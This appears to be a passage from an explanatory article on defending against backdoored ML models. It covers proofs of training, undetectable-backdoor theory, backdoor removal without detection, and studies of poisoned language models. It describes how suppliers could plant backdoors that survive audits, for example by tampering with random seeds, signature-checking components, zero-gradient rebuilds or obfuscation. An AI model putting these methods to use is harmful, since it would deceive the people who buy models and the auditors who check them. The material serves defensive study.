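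Unlike someone who stole the model, a supplier who planted a backdoor really did the training and only has to leave something out of the record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this case. The verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and tries to determine whether training on that data produced the weights.

One of their checks uses memorisation. For a training example d and weights W, they compute

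M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

A language model fits an example slightly better just after training on it, then partly forgets it. The model's fit to an example should therefore improve at the first checkpoint after the trainer claims to have used it. If it doesn't, the trainer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the example.

Another check stops the trainer from finding a second, innocent-looking dataset that would explain the same weights. The trainer must compute the random seed from the data:

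s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand )

H is a hash function, ∘ joins the codes together, and s_rand is a short random number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed and therefore produces a completely different run.

Choi and colleagues tested methods for checking training records on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion. Their new checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. They detected invented checkpoints, records combined from two runs, and records that listed more data than the trainer had used.

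Undisclosed extra data are harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of documents they have never seen. The verifier can still retrain a suspicious segment and compare the weights. This revealed extra data amounting to 5% of one of the 18 segments, or about 0.3% of the whole run. But the poisoned share of the training text in Souly and colleagues' largest model was over a thousand times smaller. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through a few extra documents or a small edit to the weights.

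*OPEN-1B* (2026) removes the need for a tolerance. Its developers fixed the order of every calculation in training, so anyone can replay a step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same numbers. Adding even one undisclosed example to a step would normally change its result. The developers released the model with its pre-training data, code and all checkpoints. Someone still has to replay an altered step to find it, but many people can share the work.

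### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, a trainer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they followed a procedure without revealing the data or the weights. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The difficulty is that these proofs are slow to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier.

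Proofs for adapters are more practical because only the small added matrices change. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving per step for an adapter of size 8 and 31 seconds for size 16, so 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days. The stranger who made the firm's adapter could conceivably have supplied such a proof.

Liang and colleagues avoid that computation by having the trainer prove the finished model's loss instead. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds. The proof shows that the model performs as advertised, but not how it was trained. A backdoored model would normally pass, since the auditor's text is unlikely to contain the trigger.

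None of these schemes has covered the full training of a model close in size to today's leading ones. The largest complete run with a record that outsiders can replay is *OPEN-1B*, which has about a billion parameters, judging by its name.

### A truthful record of poisoned training

Even a perfect proof of training can't rule out a backdoor, however much computing power the auditor has. Suppose a supplier trains a spam filter on 200,000 emails, including 300 spam messages that contain an odd phrase and are labelled "not spam". The supplier publishes a hash of the dataset, the loss, the random seed and every checkpoint. An auditor with access to the data replays the whole run and gets exactly the same weights. The record is entirely accurate, but the filter will still let through any spam that contains the phrase.

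A dishonest supplier therefore has little reason to lie about the training method. The supplier is safer listing the poisoned emails with all the others and relying on nobody reading them.

The record is more useful if it includes the training data and not just a hash of it. If someone later discovers the trigger, the recipient can look up every example that contains it.

The recipient can also use the stated loss for purification, since it is correct in the example, but the record does not justify skipping purification.

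### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in some cases, a recipient who can't rely on the training record can't find a backdoor by examining the model instead. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as a different last digit in the loan amount.

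Their definition compares two ways of producing a classifier. Train is the honest procedure and produces a classifier h. Backdoor produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ with

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where the two possible answers are +1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient examiner can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the examiner's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

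How strong this is depends on what the examiner can see. A black-box examiner can only send inputs and look at the answers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a white-box examiner also gets every weight and the training data.

The black-box result applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a part that treats each input as a message followed by a digital signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can make valid signatures, so nobody else can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

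Someone who reads the weights may notice the part that checks signatures but still can't find an input that activates the backdoor. Purification methods that search for the trigger, such as the hypergradient method or BEEAR, would presumably fail against it.

The white-box result covers far fewer models. The main construction is for random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer:

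h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) ) )

The honest algorithm draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws the gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction works for another kind of network with one hidden layer, and relies on the assumption that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

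In this attack, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client could receive a valid proof of the algorithm, the loss and the dataset and still have a backdoored model. The client can prevent this by supplying the random numbers or generating them jointly with the supplier. The seed rule of Choi and colleagues would probably also help, since it lets the trainer choose only s_rand and not the starting weights themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such proofs suit a company that only supplies computing power. If the company also designs the training, the client has no agreed procedure to check against.

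They also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but its gradient is zero for every loss. Fine-tuning the network by gradient descent to remove a backdoor then leaves the weights unchanged, so knowing how it was trained, including the original loss, doesn't help the defender. The defender would probably notice that training had no effect, and resetting large groups of weights might still work.

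### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor even if it can't be detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses P to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

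The same approach works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the correct answer for x is 2x + 1, and a backdoored model gives 0 for x = 5 instead of 11. The defender queries the model at two random points, say 2 and 3, and gets 5 and 7. The straight line through these gives 11 at x = 5. Because the model may be wrong at some points, the defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median prediction for x = 5. The attacker can't corrupt many points without making the model visibly inaccurate.

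With many input variables, the random points must be chosen carefully, and small errors in the model's answers grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables. But the number of questions put to the model does not grow, and the basic method needs no labelled data. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

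The defender doesn't need the training method or even the weights, but does need to know how the inputs are distributed and that the correct answers are close to a function of the right kind. Nobody has shown that recognising photos or answering questions in English meets that second condition, and the paper calls its results preliminary evidence for real-world models. For now, the method is a proof that a backdoor can be removed without first being detected, but the firm could not apply it to its chat model.

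### When defence is possible at all

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask which kinds of function anyone can defend. They set the question up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
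4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look identical. The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw sample inputs, but knows nothing about how the attacker made the function. The defender aims to flag triggered inputs as they arrive, not to repair the model.

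For a defender with unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in F can give every possible combination of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best achievable chance of winning is about

1 − c · VC(F) · ε

for some constant c, and never less than one half. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, the defender fails about 1% of the time, up to the constant. The strategy is to learn a new function from small samples of the suspect function's own answers, many times over, and take a vote on the input in question. Most small samples miss the few corrupted inputs, so the vote usually gives the original answer.

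A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. A long random string may be rare enough in ordinary text, but the defender would still need unlimited time.

Christiano and colleagues show that, with realistic limits on time, a defender can protect any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Some other classes can also be defended, and defence can be faster than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether an input reaches an unusually deep branch, because a change that affects very few inputs must be deep in the tree.

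For general programs of reasonable size, however, no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions. The attacker hides the change with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the result is a reason for concern about them, but it doesn't show that the networks people actually train can't be defended.

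The table compares what a defender needs for each approach.

| Approach | Training method | What else the defender needs | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | Chosen by the client | The data and several companies that don't collude | Dishonest servers caught during training |
| Proof of training data | Stated by the supplier, then checked | The data, the checkpoints and suitable hardware | Large lies about the data caught |
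| Removal without detection | Not needed | Answers from the model, the distribution of inputs and a simple true rule | Safe answers, or in some cases a clean model |
| Detection as inputs arrive | Not needed | The full model, its class of functions and sample inputs | Triggered inputs flagged |

### How close these constructions are to real attacks

One objection is that attackers don't use lattice problems to plant backdoors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 white-box construction covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, and its designers did not test it on any real architecture. A 2024 extension to language models relies on obfuscation, which is still impractical.

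*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that when an attacker plants a backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. Anyone else with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for a defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work.

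Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attack worked and a defender could reconstruct the trigger rule. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, the defender could not reconstruct it, but the attack did not work either.

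This is a good answer for a model whose honest trainer used poisoned data, if the defender has examples of the trigger. A recipient usually has none until the backdoor has done some damage. Kaneko also notes that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

A training record provides much weaker assurance against a dishonest supplier, who can set the random numbers or the weights directly. Kaneko's proof explicitly excludes both cases. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that built cryptographic functions into a language model's weights, so that nobody without the key could trigger the backdoor, even with full access to the model. An examiner might still notice that something had been built into the weights.

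Research is also loosening the restriction to shallow networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the idea to pre-trained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee in deep networks, that even unlimited computing power would not help an examiner detect the backdoor.

Ordinary backdoors, which need no cryptography, are probably the more pressing threat for most recipients today. The theory matters most to recipients who want a guarantee. A bank that buys a model from a company it doesn't trust can lower its risk by purifying the model, but it can't treat a clean test result as proof that the model has no backdoor.
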